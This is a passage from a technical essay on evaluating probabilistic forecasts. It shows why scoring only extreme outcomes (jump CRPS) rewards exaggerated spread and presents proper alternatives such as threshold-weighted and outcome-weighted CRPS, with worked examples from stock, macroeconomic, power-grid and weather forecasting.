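### Simulated data with known jumps

The simulations test the role of the shocks more fairly, because the only competitor is the Gaussian twin and the true process is known. Kındap and colleagues simulated an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is pulled back towards a long-run mean after each shock, and a double-well system, which can jump between two stable levels. For each of nine values of α from 1.1 to 1.9, they generated 50 series with different drift parameters and added measurement noise at two levels. The true shocks were α-stable jumps, so the heavy-tailed model should score better.

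It usually scores lower than the twin. For the double-well system with the higher noise, its average CRPS is 0.15 against the twin's 0.37, and its average jump CRPS at the 99th percentile is 0.52 against 0.74. For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, its average jump CRPS at the same percentile is 1.12 against 1.30.

But on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with α = 1.3, the Gaussian twin scores better at the 99th percentile, with 3.01 against 3.20. It is also better by 0.01 at the 97.5th percentile, and by 0.01 at the 99th when α = 1.4. So a model with the wrong kind of shocks can score better than one with the right kind on the largest moves, where the shocks should matter most.

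This may be partly luck. The heavy-tailed model's jump CRPS at the 99th percentile is 0.67 for α = 1.2, 3.20 for α = 1.3 and 1.26 for α = 1.4, even though the tails get lighter as α rises. A few very large jumps probably dominate some of these averages, which converge very slowly when outcomes have infinite variance.

The lead doesn't grow in the tail here either. On the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, it falls from 0.25 (34%) at the 90th percentile to 0.18 (14%) at the 99th. On the higher-noise double-well system, the absolute lead is almost constant, at 0.21 and 0.22, but the relative lead falls from 49% to 30%.

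The tables also seem to contain a mistake. The jump CRPS values for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process are identical at the two noise levels in every cell, although the average CRPS values differ. At α = 1.8, for example, the twin's jump CRPS at the 90th percentile is 0.84 in both tables, but its average CRPS is 0.80 with the lower noise and 0.36 with the higher. The jump CRPS values fit the lower noise level better, and the two sets of them should count as one test.

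### How many moves lie beyond the 99th percentile

US stock exchanges were open on about 480 days between June 2024 and April 2026. About 460 remain after excluding the first month, which was used to fit the models. With about seven hourly prices a day, each stock has roughly 3,200 hourly changes, of which about 32 lie beyond the 99th percentile.

The 314 periods for NVDA can't each contain two separate trading days, because 460 days allow only 230 such periods, so the "two days" are probably calendar days. Even if every period contained two full trading days, there would be only about 4,400 changes and 44 events. Jump CRPS at the 99th percentile for a single stock therefore depends on roughly 30 to 45 hours.

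Those hours are not independent, since large moves tend to cluster. Many are also likely to be the first change of a trading day, which includes the overnight move. Pooling ten stocks gives about 320 events, but news that moves the whole technology sector can produce up to ten of them in the same hour.

Kındap and colleagues give a plus-or-minus figure for the average CRPS, such as 0.499 ± 0.247 for their model on the ten stocks, but none for jump CRPS. If 0.247 is the standard deviation across the 302 periods, the standard error of the average is about 0.014, about three times the gap of 0.005 to Neural MJD. The tables don't include enough information to do the same check for the gap of 0.209 at the 99th percentile, or for GOOGL's 0.114, which a handful of hours could have produced. Resampling whole forecast periods, with the same periods for both models, would give a usable error bar from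 the existing forecasts. Getting more events would be slow, because fitting the heavy-tailed model takes about 84 minutes per period on one GPU, or 18 days for the 314 NVDA periods.

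## Why scoring only the extreme cases rewards exaggeration

Jump CRPS can favour an exaggerated forecast over the true distribution because it covers only the days on which a large move occurred. Forecasters judged this way must choose between stating the probabilities they believe and getting the best score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Forecaster’s Dilemma* and showed that it extends well beyond statistics. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, newspapers credited the economists who had predicted it with superior skill. The researchers warn that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) adds the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, and explains that in all these cases the evaluation doesn't weight all possible outcomes equally.

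### Proof that weighting by the outcome distorts the best forecast

Gneiting and Ranjan proved the general result in 2011, and Lerch (2012), in *Verification of probabilistic forecasts for rare and extreme events*, restates it. Take any proper score S and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the outcomes have density g, the expected weighted score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy = W ∫ g_w(y) S(F, y) dy,

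where W = ∫ w(y) g(y) dy is the average weight and g_w(y) = w(y) g(y) / W.

The function g_w is a density, since it is never negative and integrates to 1. The integral on the right is therefore the ordinary expected score of F when outcomes follow g_w instead of g. Because S is proper, no forecast has a better expected score in that case than g_w. The factor W is the same for every forecaster, so g_w is also the best forecast under the weighted score. It differs from the true density g unless the weight is constant.

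For jump CRPS, the weight is 1 if the move is larger than the threshold u and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of large moves doesn't affect the ranking, because that number is the same for every model. The forecast that scores best is the true distribution with every move smaller than u removed and the rest scaled up to add to 100%. A forecaster who uses it says every day that a large move is certain, which overstates the probability a hundredfold if u is the 99th percentile.

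Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help. A forecast with a higher density than another at every point beyond the threshold gets a better restricted logarithmic score whatever the true distribution is, as Lerch shows with an example from Diks and colleagues.

### An exaggerated forecast that wins on every large move

Suppose daily changes follow N(0,1). An honest forecaster issues N(0,1), and a rival issues N(0,4), which has twice the correct standard deviation.

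| Cases scored | CRPS of N(0,1) | CRPS of N(0,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of 1.645 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Outcome of 2.326 | 1.77 | 1.44 |
| Outcome of 3 | 2.44 | 1.99 |
| Average over all days | 0.564 | 0.656 |
| Average over the largest 10% of moves | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Average over the largest 1% of moves | 2.33 | 1.90 |

The rival scores worse than the honest forecaster on average over all days but better on every move beyond 1.645, the 90th percentile of absolute moves. No amount of data would correct the ranking by jump CRPS, because the honest forecaster's expected jump CRPS is worse.

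Raising the percentile threshold to focus on the tail makes the distortion larger, because it favours even wider forecasts. For a single outcome y, the zero-centred normal forecast with the lowest CRPS has a standard deviation of about 1.2 times the size of y. The best standard deviation is about 2.5 over the largest 10% of moves and about 3.5 over the largest 1%.

The forecast proven best for the largest 10% of moves gives no probability to moves between −1.645 and 1.645. Its jump CRPS is 1.13, better than either forecast in the table, but its average CRPS over all days is 0.95, worse than the 0.798 of a point forecast of "no change".

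The same thing happens in the earlier example with jumps on 1% of days. On moves beyond the 99th percentile, the true distribution scores 7.81 and the forecast without jumps 7.85. A forecaster who treats every day as a jump day, always issuing N(0,100), scores about 5.7 on these moves but averages 2.4 over all days, nearly four times the true distribution's 0.63. Jump CRPS does favour the true distribution over the forecast without jumps, but it rewards exaggerating the jumps about fifty times as much as including them correctly.

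### Why accurate forecasts look too cautious

Besides exaggerating the spread, a forecaster can gain by shifting the whole forecast upwards, as the extremist does in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. Each outcome in the simulation is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 2/3). The unconditional forecaster doesn't know μ and always issues N(0,1), the long-run distribution. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives the average scores over all 10,000 cases and over the cases with an outcome above 1.64, about the highest 5%.

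| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst average score over all cases but the best on the highest outcomes. A high outcome usually comes partly from a high μ, which the perfect forecaster knew about, but on average two thirds of it comes from noise that nobody could predict. When the outcome is 2, the centre of the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the centre of the extremist's averages 3.17, so the extremist is slightly closer.

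The ranking would reverse if most of the variation were predictable, because the perfect forecast would already be close to the high outcomes and adding 2.5 would overshoot them. In this setup, the extremist beats the perfect forecast only if noise makes up more than about 60% of the variance. Lerch and colleagues likewise conclude that the dilemma arises where predictability is weak. Hourly stock returns are one such case.

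Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same point about forecasts of the mean. An ideal mean forecast has no error on average, because the outcomes above it balance those below it. If we keep only the outcomes above a high threshold, we lose that balance and the same forecast looks too low. A weather model can therefore underpredict a set of observed heatwaves even if nothing is wrong with it.

Calibration checks fail in the same way. The 90% interval of an N(0,1) forecast runs from −1.645 to 1.645, so it contains none of the largest 10% of moves, even when N(0,1) is exactly right. Lerch simulated 100,000 outcomes and found that a forecaster with all the available information looked biased on the highest 5% of them. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) traces the warning about calibration checks to a 2017 paper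 by Bellier and colleagues.

### Forecasts of US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues also found reversals with real data. They compared four models of quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. An autoregressive (AR) model forecasts a series from its own past values, while a vector autoregressive (VAR) model forecasts growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. Each came in two versions, one with constant coefficients and volatility and one that let both change over time. The extreme cases were quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, in each case about a tenth of the 106 quarters. These are the scores for forecasts one quarter ahead:

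| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, lowest only | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, highest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, constant | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| AR, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| VAR, constant | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| VAR, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.302 |

Over all quarters, the AR model with changing volatility is best for both series. On the extreme quarters it loses to the constant AR model for growth, and to both constant models for inflation. The constant VAR model goes from last place to first for inflation. (The paper's text says that the constant AR model comes out best for both series, but its own table gives the constant VAR model the lowest restricted CRPS for inflation.)

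The reversal for growth is tiny one quarter ahead, at 0.654 against 0.659, and means little with about ten quarters. It is clearer four quarters ahead, where the model with changing volatility scores better over all quarters (0.329 against 0.359) but worse on the quarters with the lowest growth (0.970 against 0.870).

On the high-inflation quarters, all four models score better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. The constant AR model, for instance, scores 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 one quarter ahead. Over all quarters, as one would expect, every model does worse at the longer horizon. One likely reason for the reversal is that forecasts tend to be wider at longer horizons, which helps on extreme outcomes. Width may also explain the constant models' success, since they generally had wider intervals than the models with changing volatility.

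Human forecasters show a similar pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, in which those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse over all outcomes.

### Large imbalances on the Belgian power grid

Researchers still use restricted scores. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two weather studies, from 2024 and 2026, that evaluated forecasts only when an extreme event occurred. An example from electricity shows how much the results reported alongside such scores matter.

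A grid operator has to activate reserves when supply and demand differ. Van Gompel, Claessens and Develder (2024), in *Probabilistic forecasting of power system imbalance using neural network-based ensembles*, forecast this imbalance for Belgium by averaging 21 neural networks. They report the CRPS over all cases, and separately for cases where the actual imbalance exceeded 500 megawatts in either direction. Roughly 230 quarter-hours, about 1.3% of the test period (the first half of 2023), exceeded that threshold. The ensemble beat the second-best model by 23.4% on these cases, and beat the best earlier model designed for imbalances by 6.5% over all cases.

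The larger figure could have come from exaggeration, especially since Van Gompel and colleagues weighted the training errors by the outcome, giving the most extreme imbalances up to 7.2 times as much weight as an imbalance near zero. As proved above, this weighting makes the best-scoring forecast differ from the true distribution. If a standardised outcome followed N(0,1), their strongest weights would make that forecast's standard deviation about 9% too large.

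Their other results suggest that the distortion is small. When they removed the weights, the CRPS over all cases improved slightly and the model lost the advantage of about 4% that the weights had given it on large imbalances. The proof predicts this trade-off, but 4% is far less than 23.4%. They also checked the ensemble's nine quantiles, from 1% to 99%, against all the test outcomes. The share of outcomes below each quantile was close to what it should be, whereas the best earlier imbalance model had slightly narrow intervals. Most of the lead on large imbalances therefore probably reflects better forecasting.

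### The ten-stock ranking again

The forecaster's dilemma casts doubt on one result from Kındap and colleagues. On the ten stocks, the Gaussian twin ranked second on jump CRPS even though it had the worst average CRPS.

The twin may have beaten Neural MJD and DeepAR because its 50% intervals were slightly too wide, which is an advantage when only large moves are scored. Alternatively, Neural MJD and DeepAR may have lost because their forecasts were so overconfident that they would score badly on any fair measure.

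A worked example can show how much each effect might contribute. Suppose again that the truth is N(0,1) and that every forecast is a normal distribution centred on zero. The coverage of the twin's 50% intervals, 54.1%, then corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.10, and Neural MJD's 9.6% corresponds to 0.18. On the largest 10% of moves, the average scores are:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Outcomes in the 50% interval | Jump CRPS, 90th percentile |
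|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 9.6% | 1.96 |
| 1.00 (honest) | 50% | 1.52 |
| 1.10 | 54.1% | 1.47 |

The wide forecast beats the narrow one by 0.49. About nine tenths of that is the gap between the narrow forecast and the honest one, which is a fair penalty for overconfidence. The remaining tenth is an undeserved reward for being too wide. This split is only a rough guide, because real returns have heavier tails and the models also centre their forecasts differently. But it supports the second reading, that the twin's rank is probably due more to its competitors' overconfidence than to its own exaggeration.

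The heavy-tailed model's first place is harder to attribute to width, because its intervals contained fewer outcomes than the twin's. But jump CRPS can't show whether its tails are too heavy, because the score leaves out the days when the model forecast an enormous move that didn't happen.

### What to report alongside jump CRPS

Jump CRPS measures how far off a forecast was when a large move came, which a risk manager reviewing past crashes might want to know. It becomes misleading when a researcher uses it to decide which model forecasts large moves best, because it gives an advantage to models whose forecasts are too wide. The models in the stock comparison were not fitted to jump CRPS, so there is no reason to suspect deliberate exaggeration, but a model that is too wide by accident gets the same advantage. Choosing a model's settings by jump CRPS would be worse, since the search would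 favor settings that make the forecasts too wide.

*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* uses a conditional score carefully. On 120 observed extremes, its system improved the CRPS by 13–25% for rainfall and 25–34% for temperature over a reference ensemble of the same size. The paper notes that this result doesn't show whether the system can identify rare events across all dates. It also compares the system with a standard statistical correction only on extreme cases, so it doesn't claim that the system beats such corrections in general.

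To interpret jump CRPS, a reader also needs the average CRPS over all cases, coverage over all cases, and some measure of false alarms. The average CRPS showed at once that the extremist's forecasts were poor. Coverage has to include all cases because even a perfect forecast fails a coverage check limited to large moves.

The simplest measure of false alarms compares the number of large moves a model predicts with the number that occur. In the N(0,1) example, about 10 moves in 1,000 days exceed 2.576. The rival who issues N(0,4) gives such a move a 20% chance each day, and so expects about 198. The Brier score for "a move beyond 2.576" over all days also detects the exaggeration, averaging 0.045 for the rival and 0.0099 for the honest forecaster. It is much less useful for detecting the opposite error, because a forecaster who gives these moves no chance scores 0.0100. The count is more informative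 in that case, because about 10 moves occur when the forecaster expects none.

The ranking above can be interpreted only because Kındap and colleagues report the full-sample scores and coverage. Comparing each model's expected number of large moves with the actual number would show whether the heavy-tailed model's tails are too heavy.

### Choosing the cases in advance

Selecting cases is harmless if the selection uses only information available before the outcome. Let Z stand for everything known when the forecaster issues F, and let the weight w(Z) depend on Z alone. Once Z is known, the weight is a fixed number, and

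E[w(Z) S(F, Y) | Z] = w(Z) E[S(F, Y) | Z].

A weight that depends only on Z multiplies the expected score given Z without changing which forecast minimises it. The true distribution given Z still minimises the expected score, so the score stays proper. This argument fails when cases are selected by outcome, because the weight then varies with Y and can't be factored out of the expectation.

If everyone can recognise a turbulent day in the morning, we can score only the 20 turbulent days in the earlier year and leave out the 230 calm ones. The true distribution for those days, with a standard deviation of 5%, has an expected CRPS of 2.82, while a forecaster who doubles the spread scores 3.28. The exaggerated forecast does worse because the selection includes turbulent days on which little happened. The test still contains plenty of large moves, since moves beyond 5% occur on 32% of the selected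 days.

A bank could evaluate its forecasts on days of central bank announcements, or on days that follow a large move. A weather service could use days on which its raw ensemble predicts extreme wind. Lerch used this approach to evaluate statistical corrections of an ensemble in the Pacific Northwest, and notes that selecting on extreme predictions doesn't make the evaluation improper, whereas selecting on extreme observations does. When ranking models, the rule should pick the same days for all of them and use information that none of them can affect. If each model's own forecasts determined which days counted, a model that never predicted anything extreme could go unscored on difficult days.

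The method is only as good as the information available in advance. In the example with jumps on 1% of days, nobody can predict which days will have jumps, so the days selected by any rule fixed in the morning will have jumps at the same 1% rate as the full sample.

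## Tail-weighted scores that remain proper

A score can emphasise large moves without leaving out any days. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so we can keep every day and drop the ordinary thresholds instead. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² w(x) dx,

where the weight w(x) depends on the threshold x and not on the outcome y. The simplest weight is 1 at or above a chosen value t and 0 below it, so that the integral runs from t upwards. Matheson and Winkler's construction already allowed unequal weights on the thresholds, and Gneiting and Ranjan revived the idea in 2011 as a replacement for scoring only the extreme cases.

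### Computing it from an ensemble

The integral looks awkward for an ensemble, but Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, showed that the twCRPS is just the ordinary CRPS of transformed values. For the upper tail, replace every member below t by t, do the same to the outcome, and apply the usual formula:

twCRPS = (1/m) Σ |v(x_i) − v(y)| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |v(x_i) − v(x_j)|, with v(x) = max(x, t).

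This works for the same reason as the distance form of the CRPS. If only thresholds above t count, those between x and x′ span a length of |v(x) − v(x′)|.

For example, suppose the five simulated changes in the share index are −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2. After the replacement, the members are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how they score on a day when the index rises by 5 and a day when it rises by 0.5.

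| | Rise of 5 | Rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome after the replacement | 5 | 2 |
| Average distance from members to outcome | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Half the average distance between members | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| twCRPS | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The forecast gets a penalty on the quiet day because it gave a 40% chance to a rise of more than 2 that did not happen. Jump CRPS would have excluded that day. An ensemble with all five members below 2 would score 3.0 on the day of the large rise and zero on the quiet day. The original ensemble scores 1.0 lower than this when the index rises by 5 and 0.2 higher on each quiet day, so it has the lower average score only if such rises happen on more than one day in six.

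The fair correction for small ensembles still replaces m² with m(m − 1). Replacing every value above −t with −t gives a score for large falls. Moving values below −t or above t towards zero by t, and setting the rest to zero, gives a score for both tails together.

### Why exaggeration no longer pays

If outcomes follow G, putting the weight into the earlier formula for the expected CRPS gives

E[twCRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ w(x)(F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ w(x)G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

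Only the first integral depends on the forecast. It can't be negative, and it is zero when F = G, so the twCRPS is proper. The weight doesn't change which forecast scores best on average because it doesn't multiply the score by a function of the outcome.

We can now rescore the rival who issued N(0,4) when the truth was N(0,1), and who beat the honest forecaster on every large move. With t = 1.645, the average scores are:

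| Days | twCRPS of N(0,1) | twCRPS of N(0,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome above 1.645 (5% of days) | 0.396 | 0.311 |
| All other days | 0.0006 | 0.0262 |
| All days | 0.0203 | 0.0404 |

The rival still scores better when a large rise comes, but on every other day it now receives a small penalty for the probability it gave to a large rise that did not happen. Over all days, the rival's expected score is worse by 0.020, which doubles it.

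With a single threshold t, the twCRPS is not strictly proper, since two forecasts whose CDFs agree from t upwards get the same score however much they differ below it. It is strictly proper for the part of the distribution above t, because any disagreement there makes the first integral positive. The twCRPS can therefore supplement the ordinary CRPS but not replace it.

### What the weighting gains

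In the example with jumps on 1% of days, ignoring the jumps raises the expected twCRPS for moves beyond 5 in either direction from 0.03949 to 0.03956, or 0.17%, compared with 0.03% for the ordinary CRPS. The penalty still comes from squaring a small probability, and the error isn't much easier to detect. The expected gap reaches two standard errors after about 3,300 independent days, compared with 3,700 for the ordinary CRPS. Whatever the weighting, those 3,300 days contain only about 20 moves beyond 5.

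The twCRPS keeps errors in the centre from obscuring differences in the tails. The ordinary CRPS ranked the model without jumps above one that had the jumps right but made the calm-day standard deviation 5% too large. Under the twCRPS, that small error barely matters, and the model with the right jumps has the better expected score.

The gain is larger when forecasters can tell risky days from quiet ones. Suppose the probability of a jump varies from day to day and averages 1%. A forecaster who knows each day's probability has a better expected score than one who always says 1%. The difference is the variance of that probability times 1.81 for the CRPS and times 0.69 for this twCRPS. The table gives the change in expected score relative to the forecaster who always says 1%.

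| Forecaster | CRPS | twCRPS beyond ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores jumps | +0.03% | +0.17% |
| Always says 2% | +0.03% | +0.17% |
| Knows that all jumps fall on a certain tenth of days, each with a 10% chance | −0.26% | −1.6% |
| Knows every jump day in advance | −2.8% | −17% |

Knowing every jump day in advance improves the twCRPS about a hundred times as much as getting the average probability right. So when two models differ noticeably on the twCRPS, the most likely reason is that one recognises dangerous conditions better or that the other often raises false alarms. A nearly equal twCRPS is weak evidence of whether either model's long-run probability of a crash is right.

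### Choosing the threshold

The twCRPS is proper for any threshold that doesn't depend on the forecast or the outcome, so users can choose one that suits their purpose. A bank might use the loss that would exhaust its reserves, and a flood agency might use the most rainfall its drains can carry. Such fixed thresholds are easy to interpret, but at some locations the observed values may never reach them.

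Local percentile thresholds make the event about equally rare everywhere. Lee, Majumder and colleagues (2026) use them in *Spatial Extremes at Scale* to study extreme heat in the Four Corners region of the United States, which runs from desert plains to mountain ranges. They convert each location's seasonal maximum surface temperature to a percentile of that location's own distribution, then examine how often two places exceed the same percentile together. The same percentile corresponds to different temperatures in the desert and the mountains, and in winter and summer. Past records, which Van Velthoven and colleagues used, are a more extreme kind of local threshold.

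The percentile that sets the threshold should come from data that precede the test. For Swiss rainfall, Allen and colleagues used a threshold of 50 millimetres a day, roughly the 99th percentile of their training data. A percentile of the test outcomes is the same for every model and usually does little harm. But the weight then depends on the outcomes, so the proof that the score is proper no longer strictly applies.

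A threshold can also change from day to day if it uses only information available before the outcome. For a share index, it could be three times the previous month's volatility, computed once and applied to all models. This tests whether a model can predict moves that are large for current conditions, whereas a fixed 5% threshold mostly tests whether it can identify turbulent periods.

Researchers should choose the threshold before they see any scores. Each threshold gives a proper score, but someone who tries twenty and reports only the one where a favoured model wins has still picked the result. Publishing scores for several thresholds fixed in advance avoids this and also shows which thresholds leave too few events. A year of trading has only two or three days beyond the 99th percentile.

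A smooth weight avoids a sharp cut-off. If w(x) is the cumulative function of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the weight climbs gradually from 0 to 1 around μ. The transformation becomes

v(x) = (x − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (x − μ)/σ.

Because this weight is positive everywhere, the score is strictly proper. The price is that ordinary outcomes regain some influence.

### Thresholds taken from the forecast itself

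The Tail-CRPS in *DeepLévy* is not proper because its boundaries are the forecast's own 10% and 90% quantiles, which the forecaster can move.

A forecast that puts 11% of its probability at −1,000, 11% at +1,000 and the rest at zero shows how badly the Tail-CRPS fails. Its 10% quantile is −1,000 and its 90% quantile is +1,000, so the score covers only thresholds outside that range. For any outcome within the range, the forecast's cumulative distribution equals the outcome's step function at those thresholds, so the Tail-CRPS is zero, the best possible value. The ordinary CRPS of the same forecast is about 24 when the outcome is near zero.

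Less extreme forecasts can also score better than the correct one. If the truth is N(0,1), the correct forecast has an expected Tail-CRPS of 0.090. Doubling its standard deviation moves the boundaries from ±1.28 to ±2.56 and lowers the expected score to 0.013, about a seventh of the correct forecast's score.

In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that the score is not strictly proper and that "a model can reduce penalty by widening dispersion". They name fixed external thresholds as a stricter alternative. Their model has the best Tail-CRPS, 0.461, against 0.479 for the best of the other methods, a mixture of Student's t distributions. On the ordinary CRPS, their model does worse than the mixture, 0.293 against 0.266.

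The model's lead on the Tail-CRPS probably isn't due to overly wide forecasts. Only 97.6% of outcomes fell below its 99.5% quantile, so its extreme upper quantiles were still too low. The runner-up's 99.5% quantile was lower still, with 96.5% of outcomes below it. But the Tail-CRPS can't establish which model has the better tails. The choice of test data is also a problem, because for bitcoin returns and COVID-19 cases the researchers averaged the results over periods they had selected for heavy tails. If they used the outcomes in those periods to select them, the selection favours wide forecasts for the same reason that jump CRPS does.

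There is a proper way to concentrate on the outer tenths of each forecast. The quantile-weighted CRPS, also from Gneiting and Ranjan, puts the weight on the quantile levels:

qwCRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ u(α) × (pinball loss of the α-quantile) dα.

Setting u(α) to 1 below 10% and above 90%, and to 0 in between, gives a score with the same purpose as the Tail-CRPS. It is proper because the pinball loss is proper at every level and the levels are fixed. The forecast with probability at ±1,000 now scores about 20, while the correct forecast, N(0,1), averages 0.039.

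The quantile-weighted CRPS suits a risk manager who must report a 99% quantile every day. It is less suitable for questions about events of a given size. On a calm day, the top tenth of a forecast might consist of rises between 0.5% and 1%, which count in the score even though they aren't extreme. The score also needs reliable outer quantiles, which a 20-member ensemble can't supply.

### Scoring severity and probability separately

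The outcome-weighted CRPS of Holzmann and Klar (2017) repairs the selection that makes jump CRPS improper. Since that selection favours the true distribution restricted to values above t, Holzmann and Klar restrict every forecast in this way before scoring it:

owCRPS(F, y) = w(y) CRPS(F_w, y),

where F_w is F with everything below t removed and the rest scaled up to 100%. A forecaster who issues the true distribution now gets the best expected score, and claiming that a large move is certain brings no advantage.

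The outcome-weighted CRPS measures only the predicted severity of an event. A forecaster who gives a rise above t a 1% chance gets the same score as one who gives it a 90% chance if they agree on how large such a rise would be.

The outcome-weighted CRPS is more sensitive than the twCRPS to errors in severity, though. Suppose a forecast has the right probability p of exceeding t but the wrong distribution beyond it. Its excess twCRPS is p² times the integrated squared gap between the restricted distributions, while its excess outcome-weighted CRPS is p times that integral. If p is 1%, the outcome-weighted penalty is a hundred times as large. But only one day in a hundred contributes to it, so evidence still accumulates slowly.

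Small ensembles cause a more practical difficulty, because only the members above t are used. In the five-member example, on the day of the rise of 5, these are the members at 3 and 4, and the score is 1.25. If no member exceeds t, which is common for rare events, the forecast can't be scored. Allen, Bhend and colleagues therefore suggest smoothing the ensemble first, which has the same drawback as it did for the logarithmic score.

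Holzmann and Klar restore the missing probability by adding a score for the yes/no event, such as the Brier score for exceeding t. This score must be added every day, whether or not the event occurs. Allen, Bhend and colleagues print a formula that adds the Brier penalty only on days without an event, which rewards a forecaster for pushing the event's probability towards zero. Even the correct sum has two weaknesses. The CRPS has a unit and the Brier score doesn't, so switching from percentages to fractions changes the balance between them. The sum also penalises a false warning of a 5% crash on a quiet day as much as an equally probable false warning of a 50% crash, whereas the twCRPS penalises the second more heavily.

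Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel added another variant, the vertically re-scaled CRPS, which puts the weights on the distances:

vrCRPS(F, y) = E[|X − y| w(X)w(y)] − ½ E[|X − X′| w(X)w(X′)] + (E[|X − x₀| w(X)] − |y − x₀| w(y)) (E[w(X)] − w(y)).

When the weight is 1 in the region of interest and 0 elsewhere, this formula gives the ordinary CRPS after every value outside the region is replaced by the centre x₀. If the region is everything from t upwards and x₀ = t, it gives the twCRPS.

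With any other centre, the vertically re-scaled score jumps at the threshold. For the five members above, with t = 2 and x₀ = 0, it rises from 0.52 to 0.94 when the outcome moves from 1.9 to 2.1, while the twCRPS rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. The vertically re-scaled score is mainly useful for complicated weights in several dimensions, where it needs only the weight function and a centre.

Allen and colleagues compared the variants in a simulation where the outcomes came from a standard normal distribution. One forecast had the correct upper tail but a heavier lower tail, taken from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The other forecast was its mirror image. They ran 1,000 trials, each with 100 outcomes and 100-member ensembles. The unweighted CRPS could not separate the forecasts and favoured each in about 2.5% of trials, the rate expected by chance. As the threshold rose, the twCRPS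 increasingly favoured the forecast with the correct upper tail. The outcome-weighted CRPS did poorly at high thresholds because so few outcomes exceeded them, and adding the Brier score helped. The vertically re-scaled score was weaker when centred at zero than when centred at the threshold.

For an ensemble forecast of a single quantity, I would use the twCRPS. The outcome-weighted CRPS is worth adding when the forecasts have formulas for their tails and there are enough events to judge severity separately.

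### Skill scores when a forecast has nothing beyond the threshold

Computing a skill score for every case and then averaging, as some evaluations do, fails for tail-weighted scores because they are often exactly zero. If the baseline puts no probability beyond t and the outcome does not exceed t, the baseline's twCRPS is zero and the skill score divides by zero.

This can easily happen with faults on an electricity network. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, forecast the daily number of faults in ten districts of Great Britain. Each district has its own threshold for a "red" day, when maintenance teams need to be at high readiness. A simulated forecast for a calm day may contain no value near that threshold.

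In the five-member example, the baseline is the ensemble with no members above 2. It scores 3.0 on the day of the large rise and zero on quiet days, while the other ensemble scores 2.0 and 0.2. The other ensemble's skill is therefore 1 − 2.0/3.0 = 0.33 on the day of the rise and 1 − 0.2/0, which is minus infinity, on a quiet day.

Software may drop the undefined cases without the analyst noticing. With one large rise and nine quiet days, only the day of the rise remains, and the reported skill is 0.33. Over all ten days, the model's total is 3.8 and the baseline's is 3.0, so the correct skill is −0.27. Dropping the quiet days brings back the forecaster's dilemma, so a model that raises too many false alarms appears to beat the baseline.

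The solution is to average both scores over all cases first, then compute one ratio. The same applies to each location or district. Maia and colleagues left out an eleventh district because it had too few faults to give informative results. This is sensible because a ratio of two averages that are both close to zero is mostly noise.

### Choosing a region in several dimensions

The transformation also works for several quantities together. The threshold-weighted energy score is

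twES(F, y) = E‖v(X) − v(y)‖ − ½ E‖v(X) − v(X′)‖,

where v now transforms a whole list of values. It is proper for any fixed v, because it is the energy score of a transformed forecast and a transformed outcome.

Deciding what counts as extreme is difficult. A bank with two stocks might worry about days when both fall by more than 2%, or days when their total fall exceeds 4%. The second definition also includes a day when one stock falls by 10% and the other rises by 3%. Allen and colleagues give the example of floods, which can follow one day of extreme rain or several days of moderate rain.

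The threshold determines the transformation when there is one quantity, but with several quantities the same region allows many transformations, which can lead to different model rankings. For example, if we write falls as positive numbers, the region where both stocks fall by at least 2 has its corner at (2, 2). One transformation replaces every point outside the region with that corner. Another raises each coordinate below 2 to 2, which turns (5, 0) into (5, 2).

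Suppose an ensemble has the members (5, 6), (5, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither stock moves. Sending outside points to the corner gives a score of 0.31, all of it from the member in which both stocks crash. Raising the coordinates separately gives 0.75, because the member in which only one stock crashes now also counts. A bank may want this, but the score no longer measures only joint crashes.

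In a simulation with two quantities, coordinate-by-coordinate and single-point replacement could both detect which forecast was right in the upper corner, and single-point replacement generally did better at high thresholds. For a region defined by the sum, the alternative was to move each outside point straight to the region's edge. This kept so much information about ordinary points that it hardly improved on the unweighted energy score. On real three-day rainfall forecasts, the raw ensemble scored worst of five under coordinate-by-coordinate replacement and best under single-point replacement.

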